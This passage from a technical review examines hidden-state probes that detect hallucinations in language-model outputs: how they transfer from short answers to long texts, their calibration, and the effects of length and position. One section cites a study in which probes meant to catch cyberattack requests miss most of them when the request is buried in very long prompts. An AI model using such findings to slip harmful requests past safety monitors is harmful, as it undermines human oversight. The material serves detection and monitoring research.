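| Last layer, average of the output's tokens | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
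| Middle layer, last token of the output | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

These options perform almost equally well on familiar data. On a different task, the middle layer with averaging keeps about a third of its score, while the other two keep very little. This may be because the last layers prepare the choice of the next word, so their hidden states depend more on wording and format. For Qwen 2.5 3B, however, somewhat later layers did better than the middle one.

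The result for the last token fits the idea that the informative token's position varies. In another comparison, covering Llama and Gemma models, the last token scored 0.57 and a randomly chosen token 0.42 on the same dataset, but on a different task they scored 0.09 and 0.20. Outputs might end with a surname in one dataset and with the end of an explanation in another, and there is no reason to expect a probe trained on one kind of ending to work on the other. Averaging doesn't require knowing where the answer is, but in a long text it would also blend true and false statements. Rewriting each claim as a full sentence, as Han and colleagues do, also avoids the problem, because the last token then always has the same role.

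Srey and colleagues' raw-hidden-state probes read the last token at the last layer, which ProbeDrift suggests is a poor choice for transfer. This may explain part of the gap between their long-form results and those of Obeso and colleagues, but probably not all of it, because Obeso and colleagues also read a late layer and their short-answer probes still transferred fairly well. And on PubmedQA alone, changing the layer or token didn't help probes trained on nine other datasets, which still scored around zero or below.

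The type of classifier matters less. In ProbeDrift, a linear probe trained step by step scored 0.26 on a different task, and the neural network scored 0.25. Linear probes fitted in one step with an exact formula scored only 0.05. Srey and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally transferred less well than linear ones.

### Narrow data and clean data

Training on a narrow range of topics can also hurt transfer. In Han and colleagues' reversed test, the AUROC of the probe trained on biographies fell from 0.86 on biographies to 0.71 on LongFact claims, a much larger drop than in the usual direction.

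A developer would probably see a larger loss than the one between these figures, because the 0.86 and the 0.71 come from different layers. The biography probe did best on biographies at layer 26 of 32, but on LongFact at layer 14. A developer with only biography labels would have chosen layer 26 and scored below 0.71 on LongFact. The probe trained on varied topics did best at layer 14 on both sets, so a developer could have found the best layer for both using only data like its training data.

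The figure of 0.86 may also be too high. Han and colleagues pooled the claims from all topics before splitting them for validation, so claims about the same person could end up in both the training and the validation data. A probe could then learn that most claims about an obscure linguist are false, which would help only on other claims about that linguist. The same applies to varied topics, but a model's accuracy may vary less between those than between famous and obscure people.

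The two sets also had different graders, which could contribute to the result. In the main experiment, the LongFact set for this model also had about twice as many claims as the biography set (3,374 versus 1,732).

The amount of training data alone seems to matter little. When Stacey and colleagues trained their middle-layer probe on four times as many examples, its PRR rose from 0.36 to 0.40 with nine other datasets and from 0.30 to 0.32 with a different task. Changes this small can come from the random seed. More varied data helped on short outputs, where PRR was 0.46 after training on nine datasets and 0.26 after training on one with the same task, but not on long outputs, where it was 0.03 and 0.07 respectively. Srey and colleagues' results also suggest that variety has limits, since their probes on raw hidden states did little better than guessing on long texts despite being trained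 on seven benchmarks.

There is less evidence about whether filtering the training data too heavily hurts transfer. Obeso and colleagues' filtered trivia set lacks most of the partly learned facts that a model produces when it writes at length, which probably makes transfer worse. None of these studies tested this by training one probe on filtered questions and another on unfiltered ones, then comparing them on the same long texts.

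### The grader can change the result

ProbeDrift's main results depend on AlignScore, which compares each output with a reference answer or summary. This works well for short answers. Stacey and colleagues had one person choose the better output in 50 pairs from each of three datasets, then compared these choices with AlignScore's. On a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is no relation, AlignScore reached 0.84 on SciQ and TriviaQA but only 0.32 on XSum. With so few pairs, the true value for XSum could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.56. GPT-5, used as an LLM judge, reached 0.52.

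They then trained and tested probes with both kinds of label. The table shows PRR for Llama 3.1 8B on PubmedQA, the only dataset with longer outputs in this comparison.

| Labels for training | Labels for testing | Same dataset | Nine other datasets | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| AlignScore | LLM judge | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| LLM judge | AlignScore | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
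| LLM judge | LLM judge | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

With the judge's labels throughout, the probe performs well above chance on longer outputs, so the conclusion that nothing transfers no longer holds. Its score still falls from 0.69 to 0.31 or 0.46. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from single training runs on one dataset, and repeated runs in a similar setup varied by about 0.1.

In the third row, a probe trained on PubmedQA with the judge's labels does slightly worse than chance on PubmedQA when AlignScore grades the outputs, so the two graders must be rewarding quite different things. Some PubmedQA outputs are a bare "yes" or "no", and AlignScore tends to give these low marks, perhaps because they overlap so little with a full reference answer. The judge can accept a bare "yes" if it is right. A probe trained on AlignScore's labels could learn to spot bare answers, which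 would raise its score on PubmedQA but be useless on other datasets. Stacey and colleagues found that telling bare answers from other outputs isn't enough for good performance, so this can explain only part of the 0.39. Still, some of the measured loss may come from how AlignScore grades bare answers and have no bearing on how well the probe detects factual errors.

On the news summaries, Stacey and colleagues changed only the test labels. The probe trained on question answering scored 0.12 on XSum with labels from AlignScore and 0.29 with labels from the judge, compared with 0.38 for a probe trained on XSum itself. Changing the grader therefore reduced the measured loss on XSum from near-total to moderate, but on CNN/DailyMail the probe stayed close to chance with both graders.

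Studies also differ in which shifts they test. Stacey and colleagues reviewed work on probes since 2024 and found no two papers that tested transfer on the same combination of datasets. They found that 54% of the papers tested only one kind of shift, and 46% did not compare the probe with a strong baseline based on the model's word probabilities. Even with the same probe, a paper that trains on several datasets and tests on a held-out one can report good transfer, while a paper that trains on one task and tests on another reports failure.

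### Why entity probes fail on news summaries

Stacey and colleagues also tested the probes that Obeso and colleagues released, which include LoRA adapters and were trained on about 10,000 examples from LongFact, LongFact++ and TriviaQA. These probes had an average PRR of −0.02 on the three datasets with longer outputs. On LongFact entities, a probe of this kind had an AUROC of 0.89 for a Llama model of the same size.

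The two results are compatible because the tasks have little in common. On LongFact, the probe ranks individual entities inside long replies. ProbeDrift's "long" outputs average only 37.5 words, and two of its three datasets consist of summaries, which are scored by how well they agree with a reference summary. Suppose an article reports that a company cut 300 jobs, and the model's summary omits this but correctly names the chief executive. The summary may get a low score even though it contains no false entity for the probe to flag.

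Stacey and colleagues also treated each output as one entity. With span-max, the whole summary's score therefore comes from a single token, which might not belong to any name, date or number. Even with a perfect probe, the maximum would show only whether a summary contains at least one false entity, while AlignScore scores the summary as a whole.

Other methods that need no training also did badly on these outputs. Stacey and colleagues tested nine with Llama 3.1 8B, including semantic entropy, and none had an average PRR above 0.10. The near-chance result is therefore partly due to the test.

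It does show that a high AUROC on LongFact is little evidence that a probe can pick out poor summaries. A developer who needs to find statements that contradict a source document would have to train and test the probe on labels that mark such contradictions.

Neither length nor source documents can explain the released probes' poor results on short answers. Their average PRR was 0.38, compared with 0.57 for the model's own answer probability. The gap was wider on TriviaQA, at 0.37 against 0.69, even though the probes were trained partly on TriviaQA answers. One likely reason is that ProbeDrift includes the borderline questions that Obeso and colleagues had filtered out. Differences in prompts and grading may also have contributed.

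## Do the scores still work as probabilities?

A reader who sees a score of 0.7 beside a date may take it to mean that about 70% of such dates are wrong. Evaluators can't use AUROC or PRR to check this, because both depend only on the order of the scores. With long texts, unlike short answers, they must also decide whether to check the scores claim by claim or for the text as a whole.

### Claims and whole responses

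*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of calibration. Restated for hallucination scores, they are:

- Claim-level calibration: of all claims with a score of p, a share p is hallucinated.
- Response-level calibration: of all responses with a predicted hallucinated share of p, the actual share averages p. The prediction is usually the average of the claim scores.

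Neither kind guarantees the other. Suppose a model writes one short text about Marie Curie and another about Hartford, and two probes score the claims as follows (scores are rounded).

| Text | Claim | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curie | She was born in Warsaw. | 0 | 1 |
| Curie | She was born in 1867. | 0 | 1 |
| Curie | She studied in Vienna (false). | 0.5 | 0 |
| Curie | She died in 1950 (false). | 0.5 | 0 |
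| Hartford | It is the capital of Connecticut. | 0.5 | 0 |
| Hartford | It lies on the Connecticut River. | 0.5 | 0 |

Probe A is perfectly calibrated on claims, because neither of the two claims with a score of 0 is false and half of the four with a score of 0.5 are. But its average score is 0.25 for the Curie text, where half of the claims are false, and 0.5 for the Hartford text, where none are. These averages are off by 0.25 and 0.5, so the ECE over the two responses is (0.25 + 0.5)/2, or about 0.38.

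Probe B's average scores exactly match the actual shares of false claims, 0.5 and 0, but its scores for individual claims are useless. Both claims with a score of 1 are true, and half of those with a score of 0 are false, so the claim-level ECE is 0.67. A reader using the probe to find errors in the Curie text would check the two true claims first.

A single score for a whole response is also ambiguous. In *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out that a confidence of 75% could mean a 75% chance that the answer is entirely correct, or certainty that 75% of it is correct. If six of a text's eight claims are true, a score of 75% is exactly right under the second reading but far too high under the first. They avoid this ambiguity by giving each response a distribution, with one probability for each level of correctness.

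Scores tend to look better calibrated on responses than on claims. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* tested seven models, with confidence scores from sampling or from asking the model rather than from probes. One method draws 20 more responses and counts how many support each claim. For Llama 3 8B, its ECE on biographies was 0.100 for claims and 0.056 for responses, and on LongFact it was 0.085 and 0.030. Averaging probably explains much of this, because a claim score that is too high can cancel out one that is too low. Only the claim-level figure is relevant to a reader deciding which sentence to check.

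In the same tests, calibration changed a lot with the subject. When Llama 3 8B rated its own claims from 0 to 10, the ratings had an ECE of 0.035 on LongFact and 0.268 on biographies, even though they ranked claims slightly better on biographies, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.67.

### What researchers have measured

There is little direct evidence on whether long-form probes are calibrated. Obeso and colleagues report AUROC and recall at a 10% false alarm rate, but no calibration curve. AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks entities, and so does this recall figure, because its cut-off is set at whatever score flags 10% of the correct entities.

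The probes' training method gives some reason to expect calibrated scores for entity spans. Late in training, the loss compares the highest score in each span with the span's label, which pulls this score towards the observed frequency of errors. Calibration could still fail for a single model, because the probes for the two main Llama models were trained on texts from five models and their scores reflect the average error rate of all five. If Llama 3.3 70B makes fewer errors than that average, its probe may give scores that are too high on its own text.

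The other problem affects the scores of single tokens, which a system has to use if it flags errors during writing. Early in training, tokens inside a labelled span have ten times the weight of other tokens. Suppose a token's hidden state implies a 5% chance of being in a hallucinated span, a 5% chance of being in a correct one and a 90% chance of being outside any span. The weighted loss is lowest at a score of

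(10 × 0.05)/(10 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.05 + 0.90) = 0.26

This is about five times the token's real chance of being in a hallucinated span. Later training doesn't correct the scores of tokens outside the spans. A token score of 0.5 therefore has no clear meaning as a probability, even if span scores do.

Han and colleagues call their probes well calibrated, but their figure shows only that the probes rank claims usefully. It plots how the accuracy of the remaining claims rises as one rejects more of the claims with the lowest scores. Because halving every score would leave the order and therefore the curve unchanged, the figure can't show whether the scores are too high or too low.

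They also describe the probe on Llama 3.2 3B as less well calibrated, because it beats random guessing only after rejecting more than 70% of the claims. If "random guessing" means 50% accuracy, this may be mainly because only about a third of that model's claims were true. Even a probe that ranks claims fairly well would have to reject most of them before most of the rest were true. This probe's AUROC of 0.73 was almost as high as those for the larger models.

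The best direct evidence comes from Prasad and colleagues, whose probes' predictions closely matched the observed frequencies in calibration plots. The test texts came from the same model and prompt family (LongFact++) as the training texts, and the same grader labelled both. The plots therefore show that a long-form probe can be calibrated on text like its training data.

Their later test, on text from the further-trained Gemma, provides a rough check under slightly different conditions. If the scores were calibrated, the share of hallucinations among the flagged entities would equal their average score, which must lie between 0.7 (the cut-off) and 1. The actual shares were 85% and 88%, so the high scores were at least not badly inflated. This check doesn't cover scores below 0.7.

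*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) reports expected calibration error (ECE), though for a different task. Its probes estimate whether a response contains anything that its source passages don't support. A separate "observer" model reads the finished response, and a linear probe scores the average of the observer's hidden states. On 2,700 RAGTruth responses, of which 34.9% contained a hallucination, ECE was between 0.073 and 0.088 for four different observers. On individual tasks it was as high as 0.121. Each label covers a whole response, so these figures don't show how well a probe would be calibrated on individual claims.

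Probes in other settings can have large calibration errors. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports an average ECE of 0.34 for linear probes on medical questions, although the probes ranked statements well. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tested a probe that predicts whether a model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. Its ECE was between 0.10 and 0.14 on familiar data and 0.81 on an outside benchmark.

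None of these studies measures the calibration of a short-answer probe on claims in long texts. Srey and colleagues report ECE, but only for short benchmarks. Any prediction of how the transfer affects calibration therefore has to rely on theory and what is known about the data.

### Correcting for the base rate

One source of error is easy to calculate. Suppose a probe trained on a balanced set of trivia answers is perfectly calibrated on such answers, and it gives an entity a score of 0.8. In the balanced set, this score is four times as common among hallucinated answers as among correct ones. For example, 8% of the hallucinated answers and 2% of the correct ones might get it.

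Now take 1,000 entities from long texts, 100 of them hallucinated. If the same percentages apply, 8 hallucinated entities and 18 correct ones get a score of 0.8. The chance that an entity with that score is hallucinated is 8/26, or 0.31.

The general formula uses odds, where a probability p has odds of p/(1 − p). If π₀ is the base rate in the training data and π₁ is the base rate in the new text, the corrected probability p′ satisfies

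p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) × [π₁/(1 − π₁)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)]

In the example, the odds of 4 become 4 × (0.1/0.9)/(0.5/0.5) = 0.44, which is again a probability of 0.31. For a linear probe, the correction lowers the intercept b by ln 9, or about 2.2. The weights and the ranking stay the same.

| Score from a probe trained on balanced data | Corrected for a 10% base rate | Corrected for 30% | Corrected for 67% |
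|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.995 |

If 10% of entities are false, the original scores are too high, and an entity with a score of 0.90 is as likely to be true as false. If 67% are false, the original scores are too low.

The formula also suggests an explanation for the ECE that Rathmayr and colleagues found. They trained their probes with class weights that make hallucinated and correct responses count equally, so the scores are suited to a base rate of 50%. Suppose the scores of such a probe follow the two-cloud model used above for changes of direction. With an AUROC of 0.89 and perfect calibration on balanced data, it would give hallucinated responses an average score of 0.73 and correct ones 0.27. At a base rate of 34.9%, its average score would be

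0.349 × 0.73 + 0.651 × 0.27 = 0.43

That is about 0.08 too high. Since every score is too high, ECE would also be about 0.08, in the middle of the reported range. The class weights could therefore account for all of the measured error, and changing the intercept might remove most of it.

As further evidence that the scores are usable as probabilities, Rathmayr and colleagues report that flagging responses with scores above 0.5 gives nearly the best possible F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall). This doesn't show good calibration, because with calibrated scores the cut-off that maximises F1 is half of the best F1, or about 0.38 here. A score of 0.5 from a probe trained with balanced classes corresponds to a corrected probability of 0.35, which happens to be close to that cut-off.

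The coincidence does not hold at other base rates. Only 9% of GPT-4's responses and 10% of GPT-3.5-turbo's contained a hallucination, and F1 at the same cut-off fell to about 0.40 for both models. At a 10% base rate, the same calculation gives an average score of 0.32, about three times the real rate.

Using one correction for all texts can also hide large errors. In Srey and colleagues' long texts, the share of false claims ranged from 5% to 67%, depending on the model and subject. Suppose half of the claims a probe scores come from each extreme, and a developer corrects the scores for the average base rate of 36%. An original score of 0.5 becomes 0.36 in both halves. Among claims with this score, the share that is false is 5% in one half and 67% in the other. These average 36%, so the probe looks perfectly calibrated on the pooled data although it is badly wrong on both kinds of text.

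### Why the correction isn't enough for long texts

The correction assumes label shift, meaning that only the base rate changes between settings. Hallucinated items must have the same distribution of hidden states in both settings, and so must correct items. Under covariate shift, the distribution of hidden states changes but the risk of hallucination for a given hidden state stays the same, so a well-calibrated probe needs no correction. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of calibration across subject areas, treats these as separate hypotheses that need separate tests.

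Moving from trivia to long texts probably violates both assumptions. Both groups of items look different in the two settings, because earlier sentences influence the claims in long texts and the filtered trivia set lacks doubtful facts. Claude's labels are also stricter, so the same hidden state can carry a different risk of being labelled hallucinated.

AUROC provides a simple test for label shift because it doesn't depend on the base rate. If the distribution within each group stayed the same, a probe's AUROC would be the same on trivia and on long texts. Short-answer probes had an estimated AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75 on LongFact but probably above 0.9 on TriviaQA, so more than the base rate must have changed.

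The two-cloud model illustrates the resulting error. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.92 on balanced trivia and 0.74 on long texts, and the clouds move closer together without changing their spread or midpoint. A score of 0.8 then means that the hidden state is four times as likely to come from a hallucinated item as from a correct one on trivia, but only 1.9 times as likely on long texts. At a base rate of 10%, the real risk on long texts is 0.17, so the corrected value of 0.31 is almost twice too high.

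A developer also needs to know the new base rate, and estimating it usually requires some labels. Some methods estimate it without labels, but *Have I Seen Enough?* describes a case where they can't work. These methods start from the share of items the probe flags, which is misleading when the cut-off no longer suits the data.

### Three faults on a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram shows how far off the scores are and in which direction, which a single ECE figure can't. It groups the scores into bins, as ECE does, and plots each bin's observed share of hallucinations against its average score. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal.

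The following table shows the shares that three different faults would produce. The first column of results is for a probe trained on balanced data and tested at a 10% base rate. The second is for a probe whose log-odds are twice as large as they should be. The third is for a probe with no information about errors, again at a 10% base rate.

| Score | Wrong base rate | Scores too extreme | Lost ranking |
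|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.10 |

When the base rate is wrong, all the points lie on the same side of the diagonal but still rise with the score. When scores are too extreme, the points cross the diagonal, because low scores are too low and high scores are too high. When the ranking is lost, the points form a flat line at the base rate.

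One equation covers all three patterns. If p is the probe's score and q is the observed share of hallucinations at that score, then

ln(q/(1 − q)) = a + c × ln(p/(1 − p))

A calibrated probe has a = 0 and c = 1. A wrong base rate changes only a. Scores that are too extreme give a c between 0 and 1, and scores that have lost all ranking ability give c = 0. In the example with an AUROC of 0.74, c would be about 0.46, and the lower base rate would also change a. A short-answer probe used on long texts probably has the wrong base rate, scores that are too extreme, and some loss of ranking ability. Filtering the trivia set makes extreme scores even more likely.

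Rescaling can repair the first two faults if there are enough labels to estimate a and c. For example, the video probe in *Have I Seen Enough?* had an accuracy of 14% on the outside benchmark with the old cut-off and 87% with one chosen for the new data. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, fitting an equation of this kind only partly repaired the medical probes, reducing their average ECE from 0.34 to 0.135.

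Rescaling can calibrate weak scores but cannot restore a lost ranking. Srey and colleagues' short-answer probes on raw hidden states had an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.59 on long texts. Under the two-cloud model, a perfectly calibrated probe with an AUROC of 0.58 and a base rate of 20% would give nearly all claims a score between about 0.12 and 0.30. With an AUROC of 0.85, the scores would run from below 0.01 to about 0.8, so only this second probe would be much help in choosing which claims to check.

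A low ECE therefore means little without a measure of ranking such as AUROC. In *HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of hallucination detectors, the best-calibrated method had an ECE of 0.083 but an AUROC of 0.53, hardly better than guessing. Another method ranked better, with an AUROC of 0.64, but had an ECE of 0.372. Most of its scores were between 0.05 and 0.20, while the actual hallucination rates at those scores were between 39% and 69%.

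ECE also depends on how one chooses the bins. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* therefore relies mainly on the logistic loss and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between score and label:

Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A perfect probe has a Brier score of 0. In the biography with ten entity spans and one error, a probe that gives every span 0.10 has an ECE of 0 but a Brier score of 0.09, because it doesn't separate the error from the correct spans. The probe that ranked "Vienna" first but gave the correct spans 0.65 or 0.75 has a much worse Brier score of 0.44. The Brier score penalises both poor ranking and poor calibration, so it is a useful overall measure but a poor guide to which one caused a bad score.

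### The model's confidence or a verifier's verdict?

Prasad and colleagues train the probe to reproduce the labels of Gemini with web search, so even a perfectly calibrated score estimates how often Gemini would reject such a claim. They treat the score as the probed model's own belief, or uncertainty, about whether the claim is true, but the two can differ. For example, a model may confidently repeat a popular myth, and a good probe would still give the myth a high score if the model's hidden states for it resemble those for other claims that Gemini rejected.

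The information behind the score comes from the model that reads the text. Obeso and colleagues found that all their probes did worse on text from larger models. They suggest that a small model may lack the knowledge to recognise a larger model's true statements, which fits the idea that the probe draws on what the reading model knows. But that knowledge need not match the confidence the model expresses. When Rathmayr and colleagues asked their observer models directly whether a response contained unsupported content, the answers had AUROCs of 0.42 to 0.73, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 for probes on the same models. They used only one prompt, so a better one might narrow the gap.

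The training labels affect what a probe's score means. Prasad and colleagues had Gemini grade each entity twice and kept a label only if both grades agreed. All other entities went into the "Insufficient Information" group, which doesn't count as hallucinated in their probe's training. Suppose Gemini would reject a certain kind of entity 70% of the time, independently on each attempt. It would reject it both times in only 49% of cases, so a perfectly calibrated probe would give it a score of 0.49. If Gemini had graded each entity once, the calibrated score would have been 0.70.

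The choice of what to count as a hallucination has a similar effect. Of the five million entities in Obeso and colleagues' dataset, 22.9% were "Not Supported" and another 11.6% had insufficient information. They count both groups as hallucinated, which would raise the base rate from 22.9% to 34.5%. ECE is always at least the gap between the average score and the base rate. A probe that is perfectly calibrated when only "Not Supported" entities count would therefore have an ECE of at least 0.116 when both groups count, on the same texts and scores.

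## How do length, position and the number of claims affect the scores?

A short-answer probe learns from hidden states close to the start of a reply. In a long text, it also has to score claims that come after hundreds of tokens of the model's own writing. Papers often call this difference "length", but it covers three things that can vary separately:

- Preceding tokens: how many tokens come before a claim, including the prompt and any earlier conversation.
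- Position: where the claim comes in the reply, such as the third of 30 claims or the last fifth of the text.
- Claim density: how many checkable claims there are per 100 tokens.

If a user pastes in a long document, even the first claim of the reply has thousands of tokens before it. A claim 400 tokens into a reply may be near the end of a short reply or near the start of a long one. A 400-token reply may contain 10 claims or 40.

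All three could affect a probe's scores by changing the hidden states, the base rate or both:

| | Possible effect on the hidden states | Possible effect on the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Preceding tokens | The model divides its attention among more tokens, and earlier statements leave traces | The model may make more errors when it has more text to take into account |
| Position | Openings and endings have their own style, which the hidden states may reflect | Models may give well-known facts first and less certain ones later |
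| Claim density | Nearby claims may leave stronger traces in each other's hidden states | A request for many details may draw out facts that the model doesn't know well |

### Asking for a longer answer changes the error rate

The LongFact experiments in *Max-pooling Network Revisited* compare detectors on replies of up to 256 and up to 1,024 tokens. A higher limit doesn't by itself make replies longer, so the prompt also asked for about 180 words on three aspects of the topic in the shorter setting and about 750 words on ten in the longer one. The number of aspects therefore changed along with the length, which shows how hard it is to change length alone.

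Adding the 180-word request cut the share of replies labelled as hallucinated from 83.6% to 12.3% for Mistral-Nemo and from 72.8% to 14.8% for Llama 3.3 70B. The share barely changed for Llama 3.1 8B (92.9% to 90.4%), a base model that doesn't follow such instructions. With the 750-word request, the training data contained only 69 hallucinated replies out of 986 for Mistral-Nemo (7.0%) and 35 out of 981 for Llama 3.3 70B (3.6%).

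This fall is surprising because each label covers a whole reply, and a longer reply has more claims that could be wrong. The 70B model's replies were about four times as long under the 750-word request. At the same error rate per token, the share of replies containing an error would have risen from 14.8% to 1 − 0.852⁴, or 47%. The longer request may have led to safer claims. But GPT-5 mini labelled the replies without a search, and it may have missed or ignored single errors in long replies.

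The table shows how AUROC for whole replies changed from the 256-token limit to the 1,024-token limit.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral-Nemo | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.65 → 0.75 | 0.62 → 0.67 | 0.66 → 0.72 |
| Average over tokens | 0.77 → 0.85 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.75 → 0.74 |
| Maximum over tokens | 0.78 → 0.86 | 0.75 → 0.85 | 0.78 → 0.79 |

Most of the scores rise, but this doesn't show that longer texts are easier for probes. The researchers trained separate detectors for each length limit, so the comparison doesn't test transfer. They warn that the prompts and the share of hallucinated replies changed along with the length. For the 70B model, the longer test set has only 75 hallucinated replies, so each AUROC has a standard error of at least about 0.03.

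### Why later claims are more often wrong

Longer replies are less accurate when researchers check each claim. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia and Google. They found that 5.5% of claims were false in biographies of about 100 words, compared with 9.5% in those of about 500. If the first 100 words of the long biographies were about as accurate as the short biographies, and claim density was the same, about 10.5% of the later claims were false.

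The researchers tested three explanations, one of which is that errors lead to further errors. They changed a fact in the first sentence of a biography, such as Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had the model continue. The share of correct claims fell by 14 percentage points in that sentence but by only 0.5 in the next one, and the rest of the text was no less accurate than before. In the unaltered biographies, a false claim was slightly more likely to follow another false claim (a correlation of about 0.1), but the effect disappeared after one claim.

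The number of preceding tokens, another possible explanation, had little effect on the share of correct claims. The researchers had the model write 200 words on a person's career after a section on their early life. When the early-life section was lengthened from about 100 to 400 words, the share of correct claims about the career went from 92.5% to 92.3%.

The remaining explanation is that the model runs out of facts it can state reliably. To test this, the researchers compared 400 words on one topic with 200 words on each of two topics. Across the same pair of topics, the two-topic replies were more accurate by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points. So for GPT-4o, the base rate seems to depend on how much the model has to write about one topic, and hardly at all on how many tokens come before a claim.

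The test of error propagation is limited, though, because few later statements depend on an actor's date of birth. In the biography of Marie Curie, by contrast, the false claim that she moved to Vienna directly causes a second false claim, that the Curies met there. Errors of this kind could spread further than the experiment suggests.

Position has a much larger effect in smaller models. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) gave 16 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters 600 prompts that each asked for five facts. On average, the models got 51.3% of the first facts right and 30.1% of the fifth. Nearly all of them did better when they answered the same questions one at a time. If the harder questions tended to come later, that could explain some of the decline.

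Accuracy also rose to 57% after four correct answers and fell to 24% after three wrong ones. Ul Islam and colleagues interpret this as errors and successes reinforcing themselves, but differences between topics could produce the same pattern. Half of their topics are popular Wikipedia pages and half are obscure ones. If a model got 60% of facts right on popular topics and 20% on obscure ones, and no answer affected the next, its accuracy would be close to the measured figures. After four correct answers, the topic would almost certainly be a popular one, so the next answer would be right about 60% of the time. After three wrong answers, the topic would probably be obscure, and the next answer would be right 24% of the time.

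A probe can use such a pattern whatever its cause. If errors cluster by topic and the hidden state at a late claim contains information about earlier errors, a probe trained on long-form text can learn to raise its scores after an error. A probe trained on single answers cannot learn this.

The effect of position also differs between models. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) divided long summaries into fifths and scored how well each part agreed with the source document. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 0.76 in the first fifth to 0.61 in the last for documents of about 8,000 tokens. Mistral 7B showed no consistent decline, and with documents of 3,000 tokens its score rose from 0.73 to 0.83.

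### How earlier text changes the hidden states

Some probe inputs depend directly on the number of preceding tokens. Srey and colleagues' lookback ratio, for example, compares average attention to the prompt with average attention to the reply so far. Suppose an attention head always splits its attention equally between a 20-token prompt and the reply. Each prompt token gets 0.025 on average. After 10 tokens of reply, each reply token gets 0.05, so the ratio is 0.025/(0.025 + 0.05) = 0.33. After 500 tokens, each gets 0.001, and the ratio is 0.96. The split is still equal, but a probe trained on short answers would receive a value that may not have occurred in its training data.

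Raw hidden states have no such simple formula, but the content of earlier text can change them drastically. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a linear classifier on Gemma 3 27B to separate right from wrong answers to yes/no questions. They then had the model read a conversation, such as one in which an AI discusses its own consciousness, and put questions to it at different points. To measure how well the classifier still worked, they added up the differences between its scores for right and wrong answers:

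margin = Σ [score(right answer) − score(wrong answer)]

The margin by which the classifier rated right answers as more factual than wrong ones stayed roughly constant for general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum. For questions about the subject of the conversation, the margin became negative, so the classifier rated the wrong answers as more factual. Both kinds of question came after the same conversation, so the reversal must be due to the conversation's content rather than the number of preceding tokens.

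A similar reversal in a long factual text would be serious, because a probe would then give low scores to claims that fit an earlier mistake. After "she moved to Vienna", for example, the probe might give a low score to the false statement that Marie met Pierre there. But Lampinen and colleagues used role-play and conversations designed to change the model's answers, and the effect was much weaker when the context was a science fiction story clearly presented as one. They did not test whether a single mistake in a biography is enough to cause the reversal.

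*First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) found a related effect within single errors. On RAGTruth, the entropy of the model's word probabilities separated the first token of a hallucinated span from correct tokens with an AUROC close to 0.8, but for later tokens in the span the AUROC was only slightly above 0.5. Once a model has begun a false name, the rest of it is easy to predict. If the same applies across a text, a false name would be easier to detect at its first mention than in later ones. Snel and Oh used only word probabilities, but they suggest that hidden states might show the difference even more strongly.

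Two other studies measured how detection changes as a model writes a single answer:

- *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested probes just before the answer and at each of its first four tokens. For Qwen2.5 7B, AUROC fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60.
- *DRIFT* (2026) tested a detector on the same model with longer answers that involve several steps of reasoning. AUROC rose by 0.049 as the share of the answer available to the detector grew from 5% to 100%.

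Neither result shows how well a probe works on the thirtieth claim of a biography, because each answer has only one label.

### Probes trained on short inputs and used on very long ones

The clearest test of how length affects probes comes from a different task, detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts and tested them on similar requests placed among large amounts of computer code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and each probe kept the same cut-off for short and long prompts.

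| How the probe combines tokens | Attacks missed, short | Attacks missed, long | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of linear scores | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Highest value of a moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Highest attention-weighted average in any 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

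Averaging scores over the whole prompt fails because the harmless code outweighs the request. Taking the highest score avoids this but can cause more false alarms on long prompts, as span-max does on long spans. Taking the maximum over short windows worked well for both problems.

The same problems could affect a hallucination probe that gives one score to a whole reply. They don't directly affect span-max scores for single entities, because an entity has about the same number of tokens in a long reply as in a short one. If a short-answer probe ranks entities less accurately late in a text, the cause is more likely to be a change in the hidden states or in the kind of claim.

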